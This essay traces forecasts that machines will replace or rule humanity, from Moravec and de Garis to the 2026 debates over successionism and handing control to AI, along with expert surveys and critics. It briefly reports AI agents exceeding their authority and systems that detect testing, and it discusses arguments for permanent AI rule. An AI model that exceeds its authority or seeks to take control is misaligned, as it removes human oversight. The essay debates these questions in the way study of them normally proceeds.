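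Joy was too pessimistic in one respect, because knowledge alone is not enough to train a leading AI model in 2026. Training also takes a fortune in specialised chips, which inspectors could count because the data centres that house them are hard to hide. This advantage may not last. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, a project that needs 18,000 chips today will need about 100 in five years.

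### Becoming the machines

De Garis's Cyborgs hope to avoid the quarrel by adding artificial parts to their brains until they become artilects themselves. If everyone did this, no ordinary humans would be left for artilects to threaten. Kurzweil expects such a merger. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

Uploading goes further and copies a mind into a computer. In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time. It simulates each layer, lets the patient check that nothing feels different, and only then removes the tissue. If the patient survives every small step, it is hard to say when he or she could have died. Minsky thought such a copy would need to reproduce only enough of what each part does to have the right effect on the other parts.

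A scan that leaves the brain intact is harder to accept. The original person and the copy would then both exist, and few people would agree to die because their copy would live on. Moravec answered that a person is a pattern, not a particular piece of matter, so a perfect copy preserves everything that matters. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that survival in the strict sense may matter less than people assume, as long as memories and character continue. Others say that the copy is a new person who only remembers the old one's life.

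Asking the upload can't settle whether the original person survived, because it would have all of the original's memories and would say that it had survived either way. If everyone uploaded, people who hold Moravec's view would say that humanity had survived, while people who think copies are new people would say that everyone had died.

Gradual enhancement raises a different problem, because the biological part may soon become insignificant. A brain working alongside a device 1,000 times as fast does about 0.1 per cent of the computing. The Terrans conclude that an advanced Cyborg is practically an artilect, and they would fight both.

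Merging also protects only those who join. Minsky imagined minds that think a million times faster than people do. Half a minute would seem to them as long as a year, and an hour as long as a human lifetime. People who kept ordinary brains could hardly take part in discussions at that speed, much less compete for jobs, and many of them might therefore feel forced to merge.

### The argument of autumn 2026

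On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people, and that Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Musk didn't say what should happen to people afterwards, so the post is also consistent with machines travelling to the stars while humans stay on Earth.

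Samuel and Häggström had recently written about successionism. Samuel defined its supporters as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it, even if humans went extinct as a result. The philosopher Émile Torres objected to the term the day after Musk's post. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the term hides a wider wish in Silicon Valley to replace biological humanity with posthumans. Many people who reject new, independent machines as heirs would welcome transformed versions of themselves, as uploads or cyborgs.

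Some of them say ordinary people could live alongside the posthumans. Torres finds this implausible, because people would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted. This resembles Moravec's argument about competition for land and energy, but it is weaker here because posthumans who had once been ordinary people might have parents and friends they wanted to protect.

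Torres also moves too quickly from what people want to what might follow from it. One of Torres's examples is Dario Amodei's remark that digital minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". Amodei said this carried risks, and he wasn't calling for anyone to die out. Someone who favours enhancement and expects everyone to survive may be wrong about the consequences without favouring extinction. But Torres is right that counting only the people who want entirely new machines to take over would miss others who would accept the end of biological humanity.

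Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people find it painful to watch AI advance while believing it may destroy humanity, and that successionism relieves the pain by making this outcome sound good. He predicted that such ideologies would draw on existing ideas, including dark views of human nature. This may explain why successionism spreads, but it doesn't show that the arguments for it are wrong. Someone could just as easily say that people reject successionism because they fear death.

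In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) thought that actual successionism was neither popular nor common, but she found a less extreme view more common in San Francisco. An employee of a large AI company told her that he expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo had lived in the city for only three weeks, so her conversations can't show how common his view is.

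This view is usually called "handover", and it means loss of control, not extinction. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has defended a version in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI shares their values, then let it choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity". Teslo asks how they could be sure, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play. It is also not obvious why the handover would have to be permanent, since people could take a benevolent AI's advice on everything and still keep the power to overrule it.

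One reason to make AI rule permanent is that anyone able to overrule the AI might abuse that power. Wisdom of Crowds' *Humanity Matters* discusses an essay that Tom Davidson wrote for the research group Forethought. Davidson argued that if AI concentrates power, rule by AI might be better than rule by a few people. He wrote that evolution made humans selfish, while current AI systems tend to be kind and cooperative. However, training can make a system behave well without giving it good motives, and some systems can tell when they are being tested. Preferring an AI ruler to a human dictator is also not a reason to accept either one.

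Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, attacked the idea of handing control to AI in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he said that a "Silent Consensus" in Silicon Valley treats rule by AI as the best case, and that people should find this outrageous. He argued that humanity is entitled to stay in charge because it built civilisation, a position he called "human chauvinism". To keep humans in charge, he was prepared to restrict knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps to nationalise the industry. The reviewer agreed that people should stay in charge but objected that this plan could create a monopoly for companies such as OpenAI, leaving most people with little more say over the future than they would have under an AI.

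## How researchers received the forecasts

For decades most AI researchers left the question of displacement to philosophers, physicists and journalists. Early reviewers argued mainly about whether machines could be conscious, which is relevant to whether displacement would be good but barely relevant to whether it will happen. Researchers began to worry in large numbers only after their own programs improved, though the arguments had changed much less.

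### The books

Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990, shortly after publishing his own case that no computer can reproduce human thought. He found parts of the book horrific, but wrote that if thinking is only computation, Moravec's case "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one", although scientists knew too little about the brain to extrapolate from the retina with much confidence. In that case, he thought, people would have to face something like the future Moravec described, perhaps later than Moravec said. Penrose was confident that computers would stay subservient almost entirely because he believed thought isn't computation.

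He also objected to Moravec's comparisons with animals, such as rating the robots of the day as roughly level with spiders. He argued that a general-purpose computer that could do everything a spider does could also do calculations far beyond any spider, so a machine "equivalent" to a spider would be enormously superior to one. The point seems right, but it makes the forecast more alarming, because by the time a machine could match people at everything, it would be far ahead of them at most things.

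Penrose's strongest objection was to Moravec's robot surgeon, which replaces a brain layer by layer while the patient checks that nothing feels different. He argued that a patient who has lost a small part of the brain might not notice. As more tissue went, there would be less of the patient left to notice anything, so awareness could fade away without complaint, and Moravec's test couldn't distinguish that from success.

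Penrose's main complaint was that Moravec mixed established science with wild speculation and didn't tell the reader which was which. Moravec had suggested, for example, that future computers might run the equations of physics backwards and bring back everyone who ever lived. Penrose called this a total misconception, since no one could measure the present state of the world accurately enough. He would not have objected to such ideas in science fiction.

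Nine years later, three popular books on thinking machines appeared within a few months of one another, which prompted the Los Angeles Times to publish *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* In January 1999 the philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed all three for the New York Times: Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Moravec's *Robot* and a book by Neil Gershenfeld of MIT. Tech Monitor reported that the newspaper thought Kurzweil's was the best. McGinn mostly took the technical claims at face value, but he faulted the books for relying on the Turing test, since a machine might pass for a person in conversation without having a mind. He considered Searle's Chinese room a devastating argument against machine understanding.

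Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, replied that computer scientists find Searle's Chinese room argument absurd, because a person following the rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce each second of conversation. By his own figures, it would take about three million years, at $10^{14}$ instructions for each second of thought and one instruction a second by hand. But slowness doesn't refute Searle, who could say that the man still wouldn't understand Chinese at the end. It only suggests that a man leafing through a rulebook is very unlike the program in question, and that readers who imagine one should be wary of their intuitions about the program.

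Searle reviewed Kurzweil's book in April 1999, under the title "I Married a Computer". He didn't dispute that computers would keep getting faster, but he denied that speed would bring them any closer to being conscious. In his *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* (1999), Moravec again blames a chasm between traditional philosophy and the new sciences of mind. The Nature Institute's *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?* quotes Searle, who found "a series of conceptual confusions" in the book, and a review in *Science* by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who thought Kurzweil's blunders in history and philosophy inspired "little confidence in his imaginings about the future". Her criticism concerns Kurzweil's standing and is a poor guide to his price curves, which he could get right without knowing any philosophy.

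The magazine Lingua Franca raised engineering and economic objections in its article on *Robot*. It noted that a program has to ignore most of what could be relevant, which is why the best medical program of the time would prescribe penicillin for a broken bicycle. It also asked who would profit from building a machine that can do everything a person can, when unskilled labor already produces people cheaply. The first objection was accurate for the software of 1998, but today's language models would not make that mistake. The second overlooks workers' wages and the time a new person takes to grow up and learn a trade, which is about 20 years.

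Most of the attention came from outside the research community. Carnegie Mellon University's *Book Reviews of ROBOT* lists 18 reviews from 1998 to 2000, in publications such as the Washington Post, the Houston Chronicle and a science-fiction magazine. Of these publications, only *Nature* and *SIAM News*, the newsletter of a mathematical society, were scientific periodicals.

Kevin Warwick's colleagues in Britain were more hostile, and they mostly attacked Warwick himself. When the Royal Institution chose him to give its televised Christmas Lectures in 2000, Simon Colton and other AI researchers complained that he was no spokesman for their subject and might harm the public's view of science. His critics scrutinized his publicity much more than his argument that military rivals would hand more and more decisions to machines.

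Researchers mostly did not respond to de Garis. In dblp's *AI Magazine, Volume 10*, an index of the magazine's articles for 1989, none of the titles after his looks like a reply. He may have had a shorter response, since AI Magazine's *Vol. 10 No. 3* (1989) lists letters from four readers without their subjects. By contrast, when Matthew Ginsberg attacked "universal planning" that winter, the index shows two replies and his answer in the same issue. In universal planning, a robot works out in advance what to do in every possible situation. A student project from about 2005 on a Stanford University website concluded that most people thought de Garis's scenarios belonged in Hollywood films. It contrasted him with experts such as Stuart Russell, who reportedly expected useful household robots. Russell later became one of the best-known researchers to warn about losing control of AI.

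No one seems to have held the world conference that de Garis asked for. The nearest equivalent came 34 years later, in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. There 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They discussed how to make such systems safe, but the agenda did not include the debate de Garis wanted about whether humanity should build its successors.

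### A friendly panel at Stanford

Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000) is an attendee's report on an event at Stanford on 1 April 2000, where nine speakers discussed that question. Between 700 and 800 people came, more than the hall could hold. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised the event. He thought the claims in new books on the subject sounded wild, but their authors had respectable credentials and serious publications had reviewed the books favourably.

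Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel. He invited nobody who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain, because he wanted to discuss what thinking machines would lead to rather than whether they were possible. The speakers' agreement that intelligent machines would eventually exist is therefore no evidence of what researchers in general thought.

The forecasters disagreed about when machines would surpass humans. According to an audience member's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), Kurzweil predicted that by 2050 a $1,000 computer would match all human brains combined. According to the partial transcript in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec talked mostly about a more modest machine, a robot vacuum cleaner with the brainpower of a guppy, which he expected before 2010. It would map a house by itself and return to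 a dock to empty its dust. Robots as capable as a lizard would follow, then ones that learned like a mouse, and, after thirty or forty years of development, machines that could reason. Vacuum cleaners that map a house did go on sale around 2010, but robots as capable as a lizard have not yet followed.

John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, came closest to scepticism. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, he said that "progress in software has not followed Moore's law" and doubted that intelligent machines would arrive even by 2100. His example was Go, which has so many more possible positions than chess that faster computers would hardly help. He was right that searching faster wouldn't be enough. In 2016, only 16 years after he spoke, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players by learning which moves were worth considering.

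Holland added that predictions 30 years ahead always fail unless a strong theory supports them. Moravec's cost curve is a counterexample, since it held up with no real theory behind it, but his missed date for a household robot fits Holland's claim.

John Koza, the inventor of genetic programming, thought that evolving a mind would take far more computing power than anyone had. He assumed that the brain has $10^{12}$ connections that each act about 1,000 times a second, and called the resulting $10^{15}$ operations a "brain-second". His evolved programs had begun to rival human designs when each experiment had between one and three brain-seconds of computing. A twenty-year-old has used about 600 million brain-seconds, so his results were encouraging but still very far from a mind.

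The panel's liveliest argument was about danger. Bill Joy repeated his case for relinquishing the most dangerous technologies. Ralph Merkle, who worked on nanotechnology, said people should first find out whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favoured, and Merkle said he wasn't sure. Moravec thought competition between companies made the chance of stopping the research "essentially zero". He trusted society to respond like an immune system, with a thousand times as many people fighting a man-made disease as had worked to create it. Kurzweil read out a fake press release in which Joy gave up all software development, and the audience laughed. Half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that developing everything at full speed was probably naive.

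In The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine went through the title question one word at a time, starting with the date. He also gave the clearest answer to it. He expected many kinds of intelligence, which would make people freer without replacing them. Frank Drake talked mostly about the search for extraterrestrial life.

A Slashdot commenter who was there described an informal vote in which Joy and Merkle each asked a question that suited him. Joy asked who thought that nanotechnology favoured attack, and about half the audience raised their hands. About a third chose defence. Merkle then asked who thought that more study was needed to tell, and over two-thirds raised their hands, including many who must already have voted for attack or defence.

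### Two more cautious verdicts

In 2003 the journal *Futures* organised a written symposium around a more modest claim. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) argued that nobody had good grounds for dismissing the possibility that machines would surpass people within fifty years, though he didn't predict that they would do so by a particular year. He argued that anyone who described the world of 2050 without human-level machines was also making a large assumption. He conceded to sceptics that improvements might become harder to find as research went on.

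A reviewer could reject Moravec's forecast by pointing to a weak link in it, but rejecting Bostrom's claim required a reason to think that AI would take longer than fifty years. Bostrom's one firm forecast was that the best supercomputer would reach 100 billion MIPS, the upper end of the usual estimates of the brain's computing power, before 2019. IBM's Summit did so in 2018, if one floating-point operation counts as one instruction. He was much vaguer about software, where he relied on neuroscientists to work out how the brain learns, and AI companies ended up developing it by a different method.

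In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. It was the first official body of AI researchers to consider these forecasts. Its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. In an interim report that August, they expressed overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control.

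The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted "intelligence explosion" defined more precisely. The report gave conclusions but very little reasoning, so it's hard to tell what persuaded the members. It does show what a group of leading researchers thought in 2009, three years before neural networks began to win the field's main contests.

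Some researchers still dismissed such worries in the 2010s. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

### What surveys found

A panel's report depends on who sits on the panel, so several researchers surveyed larger groups. The British AI pioneer Donald Michie had already done this in 1972, asking 67 computer scientists when machines would reach human level. Nearly all of them thought it would take at least 20 years.

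Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. They asked when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The median respondent gave an even chance by 2040. On average, respondents gave an 18 per cent chance that the long-run outcome would be "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe.

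In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace had checked Moravec's cost curve, surveyed people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. It published another edition in September 2026. It asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much more demanding standard than Müller and Bostrom's definition. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

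| Survey | Replies | Share of those asked | Median date for an even chance | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% (mean) |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% (median) |

The expected date moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the two. The median answer about an extremely bad outcome didn't change, which suggests that many researchers came to expect faster progress without changing their view of the danger.

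Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 he sent one question to the 193 researchers honoured as fellows of the AAAI, and 80 replied (41 per cent). He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when it would arrive. Nobody said within 10 years, 7.5 per cent said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. He published the results under the headline that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

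Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Oren Etzioni hadn't asked the AAAI fellows he surveyed whether superintelligence was a threat. Someone who expects superintelligence in 30 years and fears it will kill everyone would have ticked "more than 25 years". Most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents might have ticked it too, since they expected superintelligence to come some time after human-level AI. The results of the two surveys differ much less than Etzioni's headline implied. Still, a quarter of the fellows, who knew the field well, rejected the forecast by answering "never".

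### How wording and selection change the answers

AI Impacts asked some respondents about tasks and others about jobs. In 2023 the first group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, while the second gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it is 69 years later. People who imagine a surgeon or a priest evidently think of obstacles that don't occur to them when they read the word "task".

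The form of the question about dates also affected the answers. Some respondents named the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent, while others estimated the chance for a stated year. The second group's answers implied later dates.

Answers to the extinction questions also varied with the wording. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the human species, and the median answer was 5 per cent. Another version asked only about cases where people's inability to control advanced AI caused that outcome. Those cases are included in the first version, so their probability can't be higher, but the median was 10 per cent. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody had to contradict themselves. Mentioning loss of control probably raised the estimates by giving people a specific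 scenario to imagine.

The format in which people state a probability can greatly change their estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates how likely humanity was to die out by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 per cent. Others answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of dying from lightning, and their median was about 1 in 15 million. AI researchers may be better with small probabilities than the public, but many of them would also answer 5 per cent when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

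Selection may distort the results further. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people from conferences on general AI put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 24 per cent on average, compared with 8 per cent among the most-cited researchers. People who attend such conferences usually already believe that general AI is worth thinking about. They also had the highest response rate, at 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the Greek association, which skews the combined figure towards their views.

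A low response rate leaves a lot of room. In 2023, depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put at least a 10 per cent chance on an outcome as bad as extinction. Suppose that only 15 per cent of those invited answered. If everyone else would have given less than 10 per cent, the true share could be as low as

$$0.15 \times 0.38 \approx 6 \text{ per cent},$$

and if everyone else would have given more, it could be as high as

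$$0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.51 \approx 93 \text{ per cent}.$$

AI Impacts offered people $50 to take part in its survey, which should have attracted some who had no strong views. The survey still can't show that half of all AI researchers consider the risk far from negligible, but it does show that more than a thousand published researchers did. Few people would have guessed that before 2016.

Being good at AI research doesn't make someone good at forecasting. In a tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions that resolve within a year or two, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median specialist said 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster said 0.38 per cent. The two groups discussed the question for months but hardly changed their estimates. The specialists' estimate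 may be higher because they know more, or because people who fear AI are more likely to become specialists. The superforecasters' records on short-term questions don't settle which group to believe about 2100.

### The forecasts as religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec, Kurzweil, Warwick and de Garis had adopted the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He thought the reviewers had missed this. Those ancient texts describe believers who are alienated from a corrupt world and expect an imminent transformation, after which the faithful will live in perfect bodies in a perfect place. In the forecasts, Geraci argued, machine bodies replace resurrected ones and cyberspace replaces heaven. He also thought these stories helped robotics by bringing it prestige and money.

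There is some good evidence for reading the forecasts as religious. Lingua Franca quotes Moravec telling a reporter that he resented having "these very insistent drives", which took enormous effort to satisfy and never went away. His hope of resurrecting the dead by simulation is hard to read as anything but religious. De Garis made the comparison himself when he called the Cosmists' cause a scientist's religion. The reading fits other forecasters less well. Good and Bostrom promised nobody a new body, and a forecast that people will simply lose their jobs offers no equivalent of heaven.

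Geraci's explanation of why these ideas appeal to people would be just as good if the forecasts were true, so it doesn't refute them. Moravec might have wanted to escape his body, but that wouldn't have changed how much computing $1,000 bought. A critic has to look at the prices to find an error in the cost curve.

Forecasters' motives matter more when the evidence leaves them free to choose a date. Kevin Kelly suggested in 2007 that people who predict the singularity tend to date it just before they expect to die, in time to be saved. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 on 95 predictions of human-level AI and found no sign of it. But they found that over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, and that experts' dates were similar to everyone else's. These findings are a better reason for suspicion than any resemblance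 to the Book of Revelation, because forecasters who keep putting the date about 20 years away are probably choosing what feels comfortable to say.

### After 2022

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. The abilities of large language models had surprised him, and he had concluded that digital systems, whose copies can share what they learn, might be a better form of intelligence than brains.

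In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton told The New Yorker that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070, and that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. His argument about control stayed the same when he later came to expect the danger in his own lifetime rather than his grandchildren's. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent, a figure he gives as a personal guess.

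Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, changed his mind in the same months. Before ChatGPT he had expected human-level AI to take decades or longer, but in 2023 he estimated 5 to 20 years. He wrote that he had read some of the arguments for worrying earlier, but had found them easy to ignore because he wanted to feel good about his work. Geraci had suggested that hope and ambition led people to believe the forecasts, and Bengio's account shows that similar motives could also lead people to ignore them.

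In May 2023 both men signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. Hofstadter had kept the sceptics off his Stanford panel because he thought the possibility of thinking machines was settled, but he had expected such machines to remain very distant. In the summer of 2023 he told an interviewer that he now felt humanity was about to be eclipsed, and that this depressed him.

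A signature shows that someone takes a risk seriously, but not how likely they think it is. Sceptics pointed out that the company heads who signed stood to gain from describing their products as almost unimaginably powerful. That motive can't explain why Hinton, who had given up his job, or Bengio, a university professor, signed.

LeCun, the third winner, still disagrees. He expects machines to surpass people one day, but he argues that language models won't do so because they learn from text. Text, he says, contains far less about the physical world than a small child takes in through its eyes. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds models of the world from video and other sensory data. He also thinks a wish to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence, so engineers can build machines without it.

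Many researchers shared LeCun's doubts about the method. In an AAAI survey published in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The mathematical results of 2026 count against the stronger claim that language models can't reason, but the slow progress of household robots fits LeCun's view of what text leaves out. His argument about dominance is less reassuring, because the AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026 did so while pursuing tasks people had given them, which required no desire to dominate.

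Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the last step of the forecast. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes what a system can do from the power people give it. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise themselves around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, because hospitals, banks and courts change slowly and have good reasons to. They also expect more human work to consist of directing and checking machines as machines take over tasks. This is the most useful of the dissenting arguments because it can be right even if machines become as capable as Moravec predicted. Its weak point is that the competitive pressure he described could force these institutions to move faster.

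Other critics think the whole discussion does harm. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), treat talk of superintelligence as another form of hype, which distracts from surveillance, bad working conditions and automated decisions that already hurt people. In experiments published the same year, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but they remained just as worried about the harms AI was already causing and still ranked those as more serious.
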